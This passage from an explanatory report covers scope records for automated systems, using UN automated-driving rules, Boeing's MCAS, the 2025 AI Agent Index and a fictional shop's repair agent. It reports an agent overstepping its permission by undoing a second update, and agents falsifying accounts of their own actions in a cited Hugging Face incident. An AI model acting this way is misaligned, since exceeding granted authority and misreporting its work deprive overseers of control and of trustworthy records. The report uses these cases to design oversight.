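Anyone can also find out who asked for the expansion. GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* reproduces the minutes of a UN working party's September 2020 meeting, held four months before the regulation took effect. Germany's representative proposed both the higher speed and the lane changes. Eleven other delegations broadly supported this and sent technical comments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party later agreed a final text and asked for a vote in June 2022. The change took effect the following January.

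An AI company that updates its agent every few weeks couldn't spend more than two years on each change, but it could still copy the numbered versions, the named proposer and the separate dates for agreeing a change and putting it into effect. The separate dates matter because the 130 km/h limit was reported well before it applied, and a manufacturer that relied on reports of the June 2022 vote might have thought it could immediately get approval for a faster system.

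The higher limit didn't automatically apply to cars already on the road either. A model approved for 60 km/h kept that limit unless its maker obtained a new approval, and national traffic law still governed what its driver could do.

Each consolidated copy of the regulation carries a useful warning that it is only a documentation tool, and identifies the legally binding document. Companies often have several descriptions of the same agent, such as a policy, a help page and a launch slide. If these disagree, staff need to know which one counts.

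The 2023 amendment also covered records of use. Future Transport News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h* explains that the vehicle's recorder logs when the automated system is active and when it starts a lane change. An investigator can then compare what a car did with what the regulation allowed at the time. The investigator would also need to know which software the car was running, and another amendment, in force since January 2022, concerned how makers identify that software.

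### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tend to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Official investigations in the United States and Indonesia traced how MCAS changed during development.

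| Subject | Early safety assessment | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| Largest movement in one activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Speed | High | High and low |
| Trigger | A high angle of attack together with a high g-force | A high angle of attack |

In 2016, flight tests showed that the plane also handled poorly at low speed as it approached a stall. The stabiliser has less effect in slower air, so engineers let MCAS move it about four times as far. They also removed the g-force condition, because a slow plane close to a stall doesn't produce high g-forces. MCAS could then be activated by a reading from a single sensor of the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

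The figure of 2.5 degrees also understates what MCAS could do. If a pilot used the electric switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS could activate again five seconds later. Boeing had limited the size of each movement but not the number of movements, much like the company whose agent could give away $500,000 in refunds of $50.

Boeing did not send the Federal Aviation Administration certification documents detailing the 2016 change to MCAS, according to a 2020 timeline by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general. The agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general they had been unaware of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by an international panel of aviation regulators, found that the agency had received information about MCAS in fragments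 and through separate groups, which made the system's effects hard to recognise.

Most airline pilots knew nothing about MCAS before the first crash. Boeing had asked to leave it out of pilots' manuals, and the training officials agreed while they still believed it worked only at high speed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about the low-speed operation. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

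Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, false angle-of-attack readings activated MCAS repeatedly.

The outdated documents were only one of several causes of these crashes. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the missing information about MCAS, the system's dependence on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor, incomplete maintenance entries and the crew's handling of the emergency. The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) adds that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the aviation agency about this.

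An accurate assessment would have given the certification engineers a reason to reconsider the risk, although it would have described the same dangerous design. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a category that required less analysis than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The engineers might not have changed this rating even with an accurate assessment. When regulators allowed the plane to fly again, they required new software that compares two sensors and limits repeated activations, along with new manuals and training.

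The change to MCAS would have been easy to spot if the system's scope had been written as a list of permitted combinations, because the change widened the speeds, conditions and maximum effect all at once. A rule requiring the responsible engineer to sign a new assessment for any of these changes might have brought the right people together in 2016, but only if somebody had the power to stop development until the engineer signed.

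### What the AI Agent Index found

No regulator requires a standard scope document for every general-purpose AI agent, so developers choose what to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Seven researchers searched documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers for 45 pieces of information about each agent. They found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries, about 17 per cent.

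The gaps were concentrated in safety. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries in these fields (56 per cent) had no public information. The share was 66 per cent for business agents, 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one.

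| Subject | What the Index found for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Ways to pause or stop the agent | 20 document them; 4 that can run autonomously do not |
| Monitoring of use | 12 offer none, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 have no documented default |
| Protections against harmful actions | 9 have none documented |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 disclose none |
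| Testing by outsiders | 23 have no information; 3 document it |

Users can often find out what an agent does, and sometimes how to stop it, but much less often how anyone tested it. Shi and DiFranzo found a roughly similar pattern in their audit of 63 public sources, which gave clear information about tools much more often than about the points where somebody could halt an action. Only four sources clearly described an independent check on the agent's work, two described how to recover from an error, and one described how an affected person could challenge an action.

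Missing information doesn't prove that a control is missing. The Index didn't test the agents, and a company may have thorough safety results that it keeps to itself. Every developer had four weeks to correct its entries, but only 23 per cent responded, and only four developers provided substantive comments. The Index also left out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally.

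Even complete product documentation couldn't state what each customer has authorised. HubSpot, for example, lets businesses build agents for tasks such as sales and customer support. By default, an agent's actions require approval, but an agent that starts automatically when data changes can work in the background without it. The software company and the customer each have part of the record because, as the Index points out, the company can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

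### System cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model or product's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The Index's findings list four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But one of its case studies describes ChatGPT Agent as one of only two such agents, so anyone quoting the number would need to check the cards. The project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), reports that only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

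An agent needs its own card because its tools and permissions affect what can go wrong. A model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous with an administrator login. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers tests of the agent's hacking ability and autonomy, and of whether it follows usage policies and resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. The Index adds that the agent works on a virtual computer with limited network access and must get the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout.

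This supplies part of a scope statement: the tools, some of the limits and the human role. It leaves out whose money the user is authorised to spend and when that permission ends. ChatGPT Agent also works at several levels of autonomy in one interface. A user can ask a simple question and then make a request that leads the agent to act on other companies' websites.

A card like this would help the online shop decide how much to trust its agent, but the shop's engineers couldn't learn from it whether the agent is allowed to restart their server. The card works best as evidence for a scope record that the shop writes itself.

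### A completed record for the checkout agent

The record below is version 3 for the fictional shop's repair agent. The head of engineering signed it on 1 March. The agent may not do anything the record doesn't list unless the engineer on call approves it and has the authority to do so.

| Field and entry | Supporting evidence | Responsible | Change that triggers review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision:** which permitted repair to try when the checkout fails | 200 practice repairs on a copy of the shop | Head of engineering | Somebody proposes a new kind of repair |
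| **Objects:** the checkout server and its logs, but no customer records or payment settings | The access list for the agent's account | Security manager | The shop adds a server, or customer data appears in the logs |
| **Actions and maximum effect:** read logs, restart the server (up to two minutes offline), undo its latest update | Timed restarts and reversals on the copy | Operations manager | A restart takes longer than two minutes, or an update can't be undone |
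| **Triggering conditions:** over 5 per cent of payments have failed for five minutes, and the engineer starts the agent | Alarm settings and a monthly test of the alarm | Operations manager | Anyone changes the alarm or the payment provider |
| **Place, time and number:** the live checkout, for one hour per repair, with at most three restarts and one undone update | The login expires after an hour and the server counts restarts; only the agent's instructions limit undone updates | Security manager | The agent reaches any of these limits |
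| **Human role:** the engineer on call can stop the agent at any time and must approve any other action; no reply means no | A monthly stop drill and the approval log | Head of engineering | Stopping takes over 30 seconds, or the shop reorganises its on-call team |
| **Further delegation:** none | A test in which the agent tried and failed to start another agent | Security manager | The developer adds a way to start other agents |
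| **Grantor, version and expiry:** the head of engineering, for agent version 5.1, until 31 May | The signed approval and a daily check of the installed version | Head of engineering | The developer changes the model, instructions or tools |

Only the signature authorises the agent to change the live checkout, however well the 200 practice repairs went. A test result can become outdated while the signature remains valid, so each entry has its own trigger for being updated.

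The record's evidence shows that the limit on how many updates the agent may undo is weaker than the time limit. The servers will refuse the agent's commands after an hour, but only an instruction prevents it from undoing a second update. If the record had listed the limits without this evidence, a reader would probably have assumed that the software enforced all of them.

A trigger also needs a consequence, or people will ignore it. At this shop, the agent may only read logs until the responsible person has reviewed the change and the head of engineering has signed either the old entry or a new one. If the developer updates the agent on a Friday night, the engineer on call may have to repair the checkout without it, so the shop should ask the developer for advance notice of updates.

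### A separate log of use

The shop records the agent's actions in a separate document. The servers write this record because agents can falsify accounts of their own actions, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face incident.

| Date and time | Recorded use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March, 02:14 | The agent restarted the checkout server | Server log |
| 12 March, 02:31 | The agent asked to delete 212 stuck messages, got no reply and did nothing more | Approval log |
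| 28 March, 03:05 | The agent undid the latest update | Server log |
| 28 March, 03:20 | The agent undid the update before that, and the checkout recovered | Server log |
| 2 April, 01:40 to 02:25 | Unknown: the agent was running, but the logging service had failed | Security manager's note |

The agent stayed within its authority on 12 March but exceeded it on 28 March when it undid a second update, even though this fixed the problem. The head of engineering might reasonably sign version 4 of the record on 30 March to permit two reversals in future. The second reversal on 28 March would still have been unauthorised, because version 3 was in force that night.

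If the shop kept the permission and the log in one document, somebody would be tempted to update the permission to match what the agent had been doing. After a year, the document would list every shortcut the agent had taken as an approved action. Keeping them apart also makes the log useful as evidence. If the agent keeps asking to delete stuck messages and the engineers always approve, the shop has a reason to consider adding that action to the permission, but the repeated approvals don't add it automatically.

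The entry for 2 April should stay marked as unknown. The agent may have done nothing during those 45 minutes, but an empty log doesn't show that.

### Keeping the work manageable

If each full record took four hours to write, a company with 300 agents would need 1,200 hours, and would have to repeat some of that work whenever an agent changed. Staff under that pressure will copy an old record and change the name at the top.

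The company could instead sort its agents into 12 types and write a full record for each type. Each agent's own record would then list only the differences, such as its server and responsible manager. If each of these shorter records takes 15 minutes, the total falls to 123 hours. However, a change to one shared record could widen the authority of 25 agents without their grantors noticing, so every affected grantor should have to approve the change.

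Software can fill in some entries, including the installed version, the login's expiry time and the access list. It can also compare them with the signed record every night and report any mismatch. People should spend most of their time on actions that are expensive or hard to undo. An agent that only tidies a test copy of a website may need just a short entry in a shared record.

### What can stay secret

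Publishing some details would help an attacker. If an enemy knew that a ship's gun ignores anything slower than 200 metres per second, it could send a slower missile. If it knew that the gun may fire at only four objects before the crew has to act, it would send five. But armed forces can publish a general description of what a weapon is permitted to do without giving these numbers, and they already do so in part for weapons like Phalanx.

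| Field | Can be public | For a confidential reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | When to fire and when to stop | Nothing more |
| Objects | Incoming missiles, not people | The speeds and tracks that the gun recognises |
| Actions and maximum effect | Repeated bursts of gunfire | Rounds per burst and per object |
| Triggering conditions | The crew must switch on automatic mode | Distances and identification signals |
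| Place, time and number | Never in port, and always for a limited time | The range, the minutes and the number of objects |
| Human role | An officer can stop the gun but need not approve each burst | How the crew organises its watches |
| Further delegation | None | Nothing more |
| Grantor, version and expiry | The office that gave permission and the date of the last review | The order itself, the software version and the end date |

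The shop can divide its record in a similar way. It can tell customers that an agent repairs the checkout and has no access to their records, but it should keep the access list and alarm settings private because a thief could use them. People affected by an action need more detail than the public version gives. Shi and DiFranzo suggest telling them which action involved them, what authority the organisation claims for it, who is responsible and how to get it corrected.

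A public summary is of little use if the confidential record contradicts it. An outside reviewer can compare the two and publish a short, dated statement that they match, with a list of the fields that remain secret. The reviewer shouldn't report to the person who gave the permission, and the statement should disclose whether that person's organisation could edit it, as METR's report on the Hugging Face incident did.

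Reviewers also need to know that nobody rewrote the record after an accident. The organisation can run the full record through a standard program that produces a short code, called a hash, and publish the hash on the day it signs the record. Any later change to the text would produce a different hash. The text should include a long random number, because otherwise an outsider could guess likely values for the secret fields and check which ones produce the published hash. A matching hash shows that the text hasn't changed, but not that it was accurate.

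Even with a reviewer, secrecy also prevents outside experts from finding mistakes. They might have noticed that the Patriot criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad if they had seen them. The US weapons directive requires programmes to document their use of an exemption but not to publish the documents, so the public can't check their quality.

### How to mark what is unknown

An analyst outside the organisation will have gaps in almost every record. Leaving a cell blank is risky because some readers will take it to mean "no" and others "nobody checked". The AI Agent Index instead uses "None found" when its researchers found no public information, "None" when they confirmed that something was absent, and "Not applicable" when a field didn't fit the agent. Weapons analysts also need labels for withheld information, conflicting accounts and old information.

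| Mark | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Someone in a position to know has confirmed the absence | The checkout agent may not delegate |
| None found | A search turned up nothing; give its date and where you looked | Outside testing of Perplexity's Comet browser, in public sources up to 31 December 2025 |
| Withheld | The holder has the information but won't release it | The range at which a navy's gun may open fire |
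| Disputed | Sources conflict; list each account | Whether operators approved the Kargu-2's attacks in Libya |
| Last known | The information was right at an earlier date and may have changed | The operator's role in an Altius strike, as the company described it in 2023 |
| Not applicable | The field doesn't fit the system; explain why | Cameras, for an agent that reads only text |

Summaries of the record should keep these marks. If an analyst counts how many of 20 weapons need a person's approval, and finds that 8 do, 5 don't and 7 are unknown, the accurate summary is "between 8 and 15 of the 20". Leaving out the unknown cases would give 8 out of 13, or 62 per cent, which would be misleading if armed forces tend to be more open about the weapons that people control most.
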